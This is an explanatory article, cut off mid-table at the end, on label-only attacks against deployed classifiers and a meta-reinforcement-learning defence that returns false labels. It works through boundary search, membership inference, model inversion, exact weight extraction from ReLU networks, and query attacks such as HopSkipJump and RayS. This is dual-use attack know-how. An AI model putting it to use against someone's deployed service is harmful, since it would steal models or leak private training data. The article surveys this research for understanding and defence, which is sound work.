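# Label-only attacks on deployed classifiers and meta-reinforcement learning as a defence

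## What an attacker can do with nothing but labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might return "cat" for a photograph, "spam" for an email or "pneumonia" for a chest scan. Companies train classifiers on data that they often cannot publish, then deploy them behind a web service or inside an app, where clients send inputs and get answers back. In a label-only attack, the attacker sends inputs as any client would and sees only the class returned for each one. The attacker uses these answers to cause errors, learn about the training data or build a copy of the classifier. Label-only attacks are also known as "hard-label" or "decision-based" attacks.

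Label-only attacks are awkward to defend against because the attacker uses only what ordinary clients also need. In *Defending against Label-only Attacks via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dayong Ye and colleagues proposed training a defender that decides when to answer with a false label. Judging such a defence first requires knowing how much a true label reveals.

### Three levels of access

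Most classifiers compute more than they return. For each input, a neural network typically produces a confidence score for each class, and the scores add up to one. A picture might get 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". The label is the class with the highest score.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) groups attackers by how much of the model they can access. An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the model's structure and learned weights, and can calculate how a tiny change to any pixel would affect every score. An attacker with score access sees only the scores for each query. A label-only attacker sees only the final label, such as "cat".

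The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes both score-based and label-only attacks as "black-box". It rates black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that the operator provides for normal use. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) gives two examples of systems that return only a decision: a filter for social media posts, and the authentication mechanism on a phone that the attacker has in hand. Such systems may also log queries and cut off clients that look suspicious.

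"Label-only" describes the classifier's output, but an attacker may have other information too. Published attacks often assume the attacker has a few sample inputs from the target class, or a public dataset similar to the private one. Some assume data from the same source as the training data. These assumptions matter when comparing results, because two label-only attacks can start with very different information.

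### The decision boundary

Returning only labels stops attacks that need scores, and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) calls that fix trivial. But the scores also determine where the predicted label changes, and an attacker can find those places from the labels alone.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. For the class "cat", M(x) is the score of "cat" on input x minus the highest score among the other classes. M(x) is positive when the classifier returns "cat" and negative when it returns another label. It is zero on the boundary, where "cat" ties with the highest other score. A label-only attacker can learn the sign of M(x) from each query, but not its value.

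Labels alone are enough to find the boundary quickly. Suppose the classifier labels one photograph "cat" and another "dog". Blending them pixel by pixel in different proportions gives a line of images from the first to the second, and the label has to change somewhere along it. The attacker queries the midpoint. If the answer is "cat", a change lies in the half nearer the dog; if it is anything else, a change lies in the half nearer the cat. The attacker then queries the middle of that half and repeats the process. Each query halves the stretch that contains the change, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1024 of the line's length, and twenty narrow it to about a millionth. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds only one of the crossings. HopSkipJumpAttack and several later attacks use this kind of search.

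Knowing where the boundary runs can make up for not seeing the scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, show this exactly for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes and a flat boundary. If the classifier's confidence in its answer is p, the distance from the input to the boundary is

ln(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the classifier's weight vector, the same for every input. With ‖w‖ = 1, an input with confidence 0.90 lies about 2.2 units from the boundary, and one with confidence 0.99 about 4.6 units. An attacker who can measure the distance can therefore rank inputs by confidence without seeing a single score. Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argued that the relationship should roughly hold for them too, because a deep network behaves almost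 like a linear function close to the data, and their experiments bear this out.

An attacker who sees only labels needs more queries than one who sees scores. A score moves a little whenever the input moves a little, so each query carries useful information. A label usually stays the same under a small change, as *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) points out, and a query far from the decision boundary may reveal almost nothing. One remedy is to work right at the boundary, where small changes do flip the label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes another, which is to add random noise to many copies of an input, query them all, and count how many come back with the label of interest. If 93 of 100 noisy copies of one picture come back as "cat" and only 71 of 100 copies of another do, the first is probably deeper inside the class.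 The count can stand in for a score, but it takes 100 queries per picture. Much of the later evidence concerns how many more queries an attacker needs when scores are hidden.

### Four aims, and how researchers score them

**Adversarial examples.** The attacker takes an input that the classifier labels correctly and changes it slightly until the label is wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one and is harder. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts a targeted attempt as a success only if the classifier returns the chosen class, no pixel has changed by more than a fixed limit, and the attacker has stayed within the query budget. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Other researchers limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the summed squared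 changes) instead of the largest change to any pixel.

A success rate means little without those limits, because an attacker who could change an image without limit could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Yuan and colleagues tested budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries, and NIST says recent attacks usually need fewer than 1,000. These are not large numbers for a commercial service. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 5,000 queries would take less than three minutes.

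In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues show how this knowledge alone can be harmful. If a model is trained on cancer patients to predict their reaction to a drug, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has cancer. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model before guessing which it is.

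Accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference attacks. Suppose one attack is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random on everyone else, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same accuracy, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of a few people and the second is close to useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker finds while wrongly flagging, say, no more than one non-member in a thousand. On a standard set of small photographs, a simple score-based attack reached 60% accuracy but found no members at that false-positive rate. *LeakBoost* (2026) still uses this measure. Many label-only results predate the recommendation, including those of Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who reported accuracy on sets that were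 half members. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks would do well under the stricter measure.

In **model inversion**, the attacker tries to reconstruct what a class looks like. In a face recognition system, where each class is a person, the attacker tries to produce a recognizable face from a name. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that the most typical members of a class lie far from any decision boundary. An attacker can therefore generate candidate images and keep moving them away from the places where the label changes. The result is a representative image of the class, not a copy of a training photograph, but it can still do damage. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) mentions a medical classifier, where a typical image of a disease class might show a rare condition.

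Nobody can compare thousands of reconstructed faces by eye, so researchers usually score them by counting how often an independent classifier recognizes the right person. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) explains how this can mislead. A classifier may pick up on patterns that predict identity but mean nothing to a human viewer, so a reconstruction full of them can score well without looking like anybody. Its remedy is to score the same images again with a second classifier hardened against adversarial examples and report both numbers.

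In **model stealing**, the attacker sends many inputs, collects the labels, and trains a new classifier on the pairs. The main measure is agreement, also called fidelity, which is the share of fresh inputs on which the copy and the original return the same label. Agreement differs from accuracy because a copy that corrects the original's mistakes agrees with it less. The number of queries also matters, since an attacker who must pay for a million labels might do better to collect data legitimately.

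Attackers often steal a model as a step towards another attack. An attacker with a good copy has full access to it, and can prepare adversarial examples on it in private before trying them on the original. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) uses a copy for membership inference. Once the copy is made, testing another record needs no further queries to the original, so a defence based on detecting many queries about one record would not catch the attack.

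### The defender's dilemma

A defender who returns scores can change them without changing the predicted label. If the true scores are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, with "cat" highest, the service can return 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the client still gets "cat". *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) uses this to defend against membership inference. It adds carefully chosen noise to the scores but never changes the top class, because even a 1% loss of label accuracy may be intolerable in fields such as finance and healthcare.

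That constraint also leaves MemGuard open to label-only attacks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of shopping records, where it cut the accuracy of a score-based membership attack from 86.1% to 50.0%, no better than chance. Their label-only attack was 87.4% accurate with or without MemGuard, because the defence leaves every label unchanged.

A label has no room for blurring. The only way to alter "cat" is to return something else, and then the answer is wrong. Against an attacker this can work well. Suppose that in the halving search the true change lies at position 0.6. The first query, at 0.5, correctly returns "cat", and the attacker moves to the upper half. The next query, at 0.75, should return "dog", but the defender returns "cat". The attacker now searches between 0.75 and 1, where every truthful answer is "dog", and closes in on 0.75, where nothing changes at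 all. One false label has spoiled the whole search. (If the defender lies at random, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts boundary search to classifiers whose answers vary in this way.)

The same false label gives a benign user a wrong answer. A service that handles a million honest queries a day and falsifies 1% of them gives 10,000 wrong answers daily. Clean accuracy, the share of benign users' queries that the service answers correctly with the defence switched on, measures this harm. To keep it high, the defender must tell attackers from benign users, often with only the queries as evidence. The defender can refuse to answer instead of returning a false label, but refusals also turn away benign users and alert the attacker. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) points to an existing attack that uses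 refusals to adjust its next queries. Developers can also train the classifier to leak less information, though this too tends to reduce accuracy.

### Learning when to lie

A defence must decide repeatedly when to return a false label, and the consequences may appear only many queries later. Reinforcement learning trains programs for such problems. At each step the program observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The action may also affect the next state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over time, usually discounting later rewards. For a defended classifier, the state might describe a client's recent queries, and the action might be to return the true label or a false one. The reward would be positive for misleading an attacker and negative for misleading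 a benign user. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) notes that this approach is attractive in security because the program learns directly from the rewards and needs no explicit model of how the adversary behaves.

A policy trained against only one attack may work against that attack and no other. Meta-learning tries to avoid this by training on many related tasks, such as different attacks, in two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the policy to a single task. The outer loop uses the results from all the tasks to adjust the policy's starting point so that it adapts faster next time. Meta-reinforcement learning combines meta-learning with reinforcement learning, and should produce a policy that needs only a little experience to cope with an unfamiliar attack, provided the attack is reasonably similar to those it trained on.

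## Mathematical results: recovering a model exactly from its labels

An attacker can use a classifier's labels to locate its decision boundary. For some classifiers, the shape of the boundary determines the model's weights, so the attacker can calculate them instead of training an approximate copy on the labels. Researchers have known how to do this for the simplest classifiers since 2005. Neural networks are harder to recover, but a label-only attack recovered some tiny ones in 2024, and researchers recovered larger trained networks from labels alone in 2026.

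### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who sends test messages to such a filter to find the smallest change that gets an advertisement through.

Suppose the filter returns "spam" whenever 2x + y − 4z > 6, where x, y and z are three features of a message. The attacker does not know these numbers, but has one message that the filter rejects, (5, 0, 0), and one that it accepts, (0, 0, 1). The attacker changes the first message into the second, one feature at a time. Setting x to 0 flips the label, so x must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then uses binary search along x to find the boundary at (3, 0, 0), steps back one unit to (2, 0, 0), which the filter accepts, and measures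 how far each feature has to move from there before the label flips again.

| Feature | Change that reaches the boundary | Weight (1 ÷ change) |
|---|---|---|
| x | +1 | 1 |
| y | +2 | 0.5 |
| z | −0.5 | −2 |

The smaller the weight, the greater the distance to the boundary, so the weights are the reciprocals of the distances. The attacker now has the rule x + 0.5y − 2z > 3, which is the filter's rule divided by two. No further query can reveal the factor of two, because both rules assign the same label to any given message.

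Lowd and Meek proved that this method finds every weight to within any chosen percentage, using a number of queries that is polynomial in the size of the problem. This means that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. In practice the method needs few queries. At 20 queries per weight, a filter with 1,000 features would take about 20,000.

The method needs features that the attacker can vary smoothly. Many spam filters only record whether a word is present, as a 0 or a 1. For these filters, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. Suppose that one word has a weight of one half, all the others have whole-number weights, and the threshold is a whole number t. The word then matters only if some set of the other weights adds up to exactly t, and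 deciding whether such a set exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The spammer can still get a message through without knowing the weights. If all words are equally hard to change, a second algorithm in the paper finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

### Why a neural network's boundary bends

The attacks on neural networks extend this idea to boundaries with many flat pieces. They apply to networks built from layers of ReLU neurons ("rectified linear units"), where each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, and adds a constant called the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs that total. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero.

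As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear classifier. Neurons that are off contribute nothing and the rest pass on weighted sums, so each class's score is a linear function of the input. The boundary, where the top two scores tie, is therefore flat. When a neuron switches, its contribution appears or disappears, and the boundary continues at a different angle.

A network with two inputs and three neurons shows how much a bend can reveal. The neurons compute

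a = max(0, y), b = max(0, −y), c = max(0, x + 2y − 4)

and the network returns "cat" when a + b − c/4 > 1, and "dog" otherwise. The boundary has an upper and a lower part. The upper part runs along y = 1 until it reaches the point (2, 1), then turns and follows y = x/2. The lower part runs along y = −1 as far as (6, −1) and then follows y = −x/6. Both bends occur where neuron c switches on. An attacker who finds them from labels can draw the line through them, which is x + 2y = 4, and read off c's weights, 1 and 2, and its bias, −4.

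The scale and sign remain unknown. The equation 2x + 4y = 8 describes the same line, but this ambiguity in scale is harmless, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight that the next layer gives it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The equation −x − 2y = −4 also describes the same line, but a neuron with those weights would be on where c is off, so the attacker still has to find out which side of the line turns c on.

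With three inputs, the boundary is a surface and each bend is a crease. The neuron's switching points form a plane that contains the crease. One crease does not fix the plane, which could still rotate around it like a door on its hinge, but a second crease from the same neuron usually does. The same reasoning works for an image with thousands of inputs.

### From bends to a whole network

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses this geometry to attack a whole network, one layer at a time.

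The attacker first looks for points where the decision boundary bends. A binary search between two inputs with different labels finds one point on the boundary, and a second search after a small sideways step finds another nearby. The attacker follows the line through these two points until it leaves the boundary, which happens where the boundary bends. The attacker then measures the angle of the flat piece on each side of the bend by taking a small step off the piece and searching along each input coordinate for the boundary, much as in the linear case.

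The bends come from many neurons, so the attacker has to group them by neuron. In three-dimensional space, two bends from the same neuron lie in a common plane, while two from different neurons almost never do. The attack runs the equivalent test on pairs of bends in the full input space. Each group then yields one neuron's weights, up to scale and sign.

Finding the signs was the main obstacle. An earlier label-only attack by Yi Chen and colleagues (2024) tried every combination of signs in a layer, which doubles the work with each extra neuron. According to Carlini and colleagues, the largest networks it recovered had four neurons, and a layer of 256 would have needed 2^256 steps. Their own attack determines each sign separately. It starts at a point where the neuron bends the decision boundary and follows the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer bends it again. The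 distance tends to be shorter on the side where the first neuron is on, because its changing output pushes the later neurons towards switching. A single comparison can be wrong, so the attack takes a majority vote over many bends. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 votes give 99% confidence.

Once the attacker has recovered a layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the next layer. The next layer's switching surfaces are bent in the network's input space but flat in the space of those outputs, so the same steps work again.

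Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a network with 935,370 parameters (weights and biases) and 832 hidden neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They recovered the weights to high precision and got every sign right. But the test used more than labels. To save time, their program calculated the boundary's angles from the network's internals, and it assumed perfect recovery of the earlier layers when attacking each new one. They also left out the time needed to group the bends, which they estimated at weeks.

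Later work suggests that the grouping would have taken far longer than that. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated that the original test would need about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to group 100,000 bends for the first layer of a network of the same shape. Their replacement estimates a neuron's direction from each bend and compares the directions, which takes much less computation. With it, they recovered that layer's weights up to sign in 6.4 hours, although they too used the network's internals to find the bends.

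### The dispute over polynomial time

The polynomial-time claim assumes the attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the attack could fail on unusual networks, but thought this unlikely for normally trained ones. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested the assumption on deeper networks and found that it fails.

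They trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They then fed in random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was on. In every network, some neurons almost never switched, and the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. The number of bends that the attack finds for a neuron is proportional to how often the neuron switches. If a neuron is off for only one input in a billion, an attacker with a million queries will almost certainly never see it switch.

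A neuron that is always off does no harm, since it adds nothing to the output and the attacker can leave it out. One that is always on feeds into every later layer. At a bend caused by a neuron in the next layer, that neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + bias = 0

where h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the layer before. The attacker solves for the weights by combining many such equations. If h₂ comes from a neuron that the attacker has missed, the term w₂h₂ drops out of every equation. A constant h₂ would cause no trouble, because the bias could absorb it, but h₂ varies from bend to bend and so the remaining equations no longer agree.

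Ito and colleagues derived an upper bound on the resulting error and compared it with experiments in which they left one always-on neuron out of the ninth layer. The recovered weights in the tenth layer pointed in slightly wrong directions. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but it soon levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the network's width.

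They also proposed a workaround called cross-layer extraction. A neuron that never switches is a linear function, so its effect merges with the weights of the next layer, and the attacker can recover the combined effect from bends there. The recovered network may differ from the original, but it gives the same outputs as long as those neurons stay in their usual state.

The objection is convincing against the original claim, since a bound meant to hold at any depth has to hold at 20 layers. It matters less to an attacker who would accept a model that fails only on extremely rare inputs. Both sides rely partly on experiment. The sign test of Carlini and colleagues is a statistical rule that worked on the network they tried, and the exponential decline was measured on two datasets. Lowd and Meek, by contrast, proved a theorem about every linear classifier with continuous features.

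### Recovering trained networks from labels alone

In September 2026 the same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They first had to replace the sign test, because walking along the boundary is difficult in practice. Small errors in the attacker's measurements of the boundary's angle can look like bends, and a step that is too long can jump over a real bend.

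Their new test needs no walking. A neuron's weights affect the boundary's angle only when the neuron is on. In the two-input example, the flat piece before the upper bend faces in the direction (0, 1). The piece after it faces in the direction (−1/4, 1/2), which is (0, 1) minus a quarter of c's weights, (1, 2). The attacker therefore compares the neuron's recovered weights with the direction the boundary faces on both sides of many bends. The neuron is usually on where the two line up more strongly, whether in the same or the opposite direction.

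This test uses only bends that the attacker has already collected. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it got 506 of 510 signs right with 50 bends per neuron. The walking test got 337 right from the same bends. Both tests used error-free measurements, which a real attacker would not have.

The complete attack also had to deal with false neurons, which can appear when bends caused by a later layer pass the grouping test for the current layer and produce weights that belong to no real neuron. Ito and colleagues checked each candidate by predicting where else its switching surface should cross the boundary and looking for a bend there.

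They attacked four networks with hidden layers of 16 neurons:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered all but a few neurons. The ones it missed were in the six-layer networks and were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The attack found no always-on neurons, so the problem from the 20-layer networks did not arise at this depth.

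The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, which look nothing like digits or clothes. A neuron that is almost inactive on noise could still respond to real pictures, so agreement on those might differ. Even so, the largest error in any recovered hidden neuron's weights was below one part in 100,000, after scaling the weights to length one. A copy trained to imitate the labels would not normally match the original weights nearly as closely.

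Almost all the queries were used to collect bends. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, 5.3 billion queries would take more than five years, and 106 billion would take more than a century. The calculations afterwards were quick by comparison, taking about two minutes for the four-layer MNIST network.

Carlini and colleagues have also updated their paper with a label-only attack. According to Ito and colleagues, the target was an artificial, untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its weights were perpendicular to one another, and each neuron was on for about half of the inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

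### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers of the past decade have used convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture. Many also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Max-pooling creates extra bends in the decision boundary, because the boundary can also change angle when a different value becomes the largest.

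Chen and colleagues made the first label-only attack on networks of this kind. These networks apply the same kernel at every position in the picture, so bends from different neurons all carry information about the same few weights, and the attacker can pool them. They tested the attack on LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. Recovering its two convolutional layers, which contain only about 2,600 parameters, took 2.1 billion queries and 12.65 hours. The attack did not extend to the fully connected layers that follow.

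The same paper reports a label-only attack on a fully connected MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The attack recovered the weights of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third, but not their signs.

### What the attacks assume

Most of these attacks assume the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers. Keeping this secret may not protect a company's model for long. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the design of a convolutional layer can be worked out from its recovered weights. Each neuron in such a layer takes input from only a small patch of the picture, so most of its weights are zero, and the pattern of zeros reveals the size of the kernel and how far it moves at each step. They recovered the convolutional architecture of every network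 they tested, from labels as well as from full scores.

The evidence is weaker for fully connected networks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered both architecture and weights in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, but they used the network's raw scores. They note that Carlini and colleagues have suggested a label-only method, counting the groups of bends in each layer and stopping when every bend is explained.

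Two further assumptions are that the attacker can send any list of numbers as an input, including ones that no picture could contain, and that the network calculates with high precision. Carlini and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their experiments. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker limited to such files cannot place a query within a billionth of the boundary. The hardness result for spam filters with yes-or-no features does not directly apply to images, but it shows how much an attacker can lose when inputs can change only in fixed steps.

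The attacks also rely on the sharp bends that form in the decision boundary where ReLU neurons switch on or off. The smooth neurons common in newer models produce curved boundaries without these bends. Every label must also be the model's true output, because a false one can send a binary search to the wrong place, and each bend takes a great many searches.

The networks in these demonstrations are tiny by commercial standards. The largest that Ito and colleagues recovered from end to end has about 14,000 parameters. ViT-H/14, an image classifier that Google researchers described in 2020, has about 632 million, or 45,000 times as many, and it is not a ReLU network. The partly simulated attack on 935,370 parameters targeted a weak network that classified only 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Carlini and colleagues give 99.5% as the best result on that test, from ViT-H/14. These attacks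 show that hiding the scores does not make a network's weights secret in principle, but they do not yet threaten a large commercial classifier.

### Why labels never fix the scores

Even a perfect attack cannot determine a network's confidence scores. The network computes a raw score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Ito and colleagues point out that multiplying all the raw scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which is highest. No set of labels can therefore distinguish the original network from the altered one.

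The confidence scores can still differ a great deal. Networks usually convert raw scores to confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second network with double those raw scores (4, 2 and 0) also gives the label "cat", but its confidences are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

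The logistic regression formula that links confidence to distance from the boundary depends on ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, which is the scale that can't be determined from labels. A single true confidence score, for any input off the boundary, would be enough to work out all the others.

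## Laboratory tests: causing misclassification from labels alone

Making a network mislabel one picture often takes fewer than a thousand queries, far fewer than the billions needed to recover its weights from labels. In the laboratory tests described here, researchers give the attack only a trained classifier's labels and count the queries it makes.

### The search problem

Suppose a classifier C correctly labels a picture x as "cat". The attacker wants a picture x′ that solves this problem:

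minimize the distance from x to x′, subject to C(x′) ≠ "cat", using at most Q queries

A targeted attack replaces the condition with C(x′) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. Any picture that meets the condition counts as adversarial, even if it looks nothing like x. Such a picture is usually easy to find. For example, if the target is "dog", a photograph of a dog will do. It is harder to find one that is close to x.

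Researchers measure the change to an image by either the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any single colour value, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.03 on the largest change lets each value move by about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Many tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 colour values, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072.

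Several attacks search over directions instead of pictures. For a direction d, let g(d) be the smallest r at which x + r·d becomes adversarial. A binary search finds g(d) in ten to twenty queries. The attacker can therefore measure g(d) from yes-or-no answers and look for the direction that makes it smallest.

### The Boundary Attack

Early attacks on image classifiers needed the network's weights. Later ones used its scores, or used a substitute model to prepare adversarial examples that might also fool the original. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, describes the Boundary Attack as the first prominent one to need no weights, scores or substitute model. Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published it in 2018.

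The attack starts from an adversarial picture and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a small random change that brings the picture closer to the original.
2. Query the changed picture.
3. Keep the change if the picture is still adversarial. Otherwise discard it and try another.

The attack moves the picture along the decision boundary towards the original. If it starts from a photograph of a dog and the original shows a cat, it ends with a picture that looks like the cat but that the classifier still labels "dog".

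This random walk needs a great many queries. Every rejected proposal uses a query and leaves the picture unchanged, even though the rejection shows that the boundary lies in that direction. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump, released in 2019 and published in 2020, to use that information.

### HopSkipJump

In each round, HopSkipJump first runs a binary search between the current adversarial image and the original to find a point xₜ on the boundary. It then estimates the gradient, which here means the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing into the adversarial region. Finally, it jumps in that direction to get the adversarial image for the next round.

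The gradient estimate is an average of random directions:

ĝ = (1/B) · [φ(xₜ + δu₁)u₁ + φ(xₜ + δu₂)u₂ + … + φ(xₜ + δu_B)u_B]

Here u₁ to u_B are random directions of length one, and δ is a small distance. The weight φ is +1 if the queried point is adversarial and −1 if it isn't. A direction that leads back to the correct label is therefore reversed, so every query is useful.

A picture with only two pixels shows how a round works. Put the original at (0, 0), and suppose that a point is adversarial when its coordinates add up to more than 4. The attacker starts from an adversarial point at (8, 0). The halving search finds the boundary at (4, 0), which is 4 units from the original. The attacker then tries four random directions with δ = 0.1:

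| Direction | Point queried | Adversarial? | Weighted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4.10, 0) | yes | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (4.06, 0.08) | yes | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (3.94, 0.08) | yes | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (3.92, 0.06) | no | (0.8, −0.6) |

The average is (0.45, 0.25), which points about 16 degrees away from the true gradient. The jump in round t is the current distance divided by √t, so the first jump is 4 units long and lands at (7.50, 1.94). A binary search between that point and the original finds the boundary at (3.18, 0.82). The distance to the original has fallen from 4 to 3.28, and the smallest possible is 2.83, at (2, 2).

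The estimate becomes much noisier with more pixels. Near a flat boundary, if the number of random directions B is much smaller than the number of pixel values d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(2B/(πd)). For 100 random directions and an ImageNet picture, the cosine is about 0.02, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The attack still makes progress, but slowly, and it uses more random directions in later rounds.

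Chen and colleagues proved that the expected value of the estimate approaches the true direction as δ shrinks. They also proved that if the attacker had exact gradients, the search would converge to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, although this might not be the nearest point on the boundary. The convergence proof assumes a smooth boundary, which a ReLU network does not have.

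The usual settings also assume that the attacker can send extremely precise inputs. *PopSkipJump* gives δ as the current distance divided by d. For an ImageNet picture 20 units from the original, a random step of this size changes a typical colour value by less than a ten-thousandth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. An attacker who has to upload such files must use a much larger δ and accept a less accurate estimate.

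### RayS

Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu's RayS (2020) does not estimate gradients. When an attack is limited by the largest change to any single input value, the best attacks often change every value by the maximum allowed, some up and some down. RayS therefore searches only directions made of +1s and −1s.

It starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture. It then flips the signs of a block of values, measures g(d) again, and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer. The first block is the whole picture, and later blocks are halves, quarters and so on.

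Suppose a picture has four pixels and the label becomes wrong when 4a + 3b − 2c + e > 0.6, where the letters stand for the changes to the pixels. RayS proceeds as follows:

| Pattern | What RayS flipped | Distance to the boundary | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | nothing (start) | 0.100 | yes |
| − − − − | everything | never reaches it | no |
| − − + + | first half | never reaches it | no |
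| + + − − | second half | 0.075 | yes |
| + + − + | last pixel | 0.060 | yes |

Before the last row, RayS also tries flipping each of the other three pixels, but each flip makes the result worse. The final pattern matches the signs of the four weights. An attacker with full access to the model could have computed this pattern directly with the fast gradient sign method, a standard method from 2014.

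In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed why this kind of search works on real networks. They calculated that, on CIFAR-10, blind guessing would need about 15 trillion sign patterns to guarantee a 50% chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient. This is a loose upper bound, but even the 50 million or so given by a normal approximation would be impractical. Flipping the signs of whole blocks of pixels works much better because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. The attack can also succeed without getting every sign right. Earlier work on attacks that use the classifier's scores found that matching the most important 20–30% of signs fooled classifiers more than 70% of the time.

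### A better starting direction

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed DPAttack, an untargeted attack that chooses its starting direction from the picture itself before sending any queries, because brightening the whole picture is rarely a good first guess.

DPAttack divides the image into small blocks and breaks each one into coarse and fine wave patterns, as JPEG does. It measures how much each pattern varies from block to block, generates random noise with the same proportions, and uses only the signs of the noise values as its starting direction. On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the average distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 in RayS's starting direction, which brightens every pixel.

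The search then flips groups of "runs", which are stretches of the starting pattern that share a sign. An ImageNet picture has between 6,000 and 20,000 runs, depending on the block size, which is far fewer than its number of single values. DPAttack also compares two flips at the same distance instead of measuring each one exactly, a shortcut taken from ADBA, a 2025 successor to RayS.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 200 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 0.05 on the largest change. These are the success rates against ResNet-50, using the version that chooses its block size separately for each picture:

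| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
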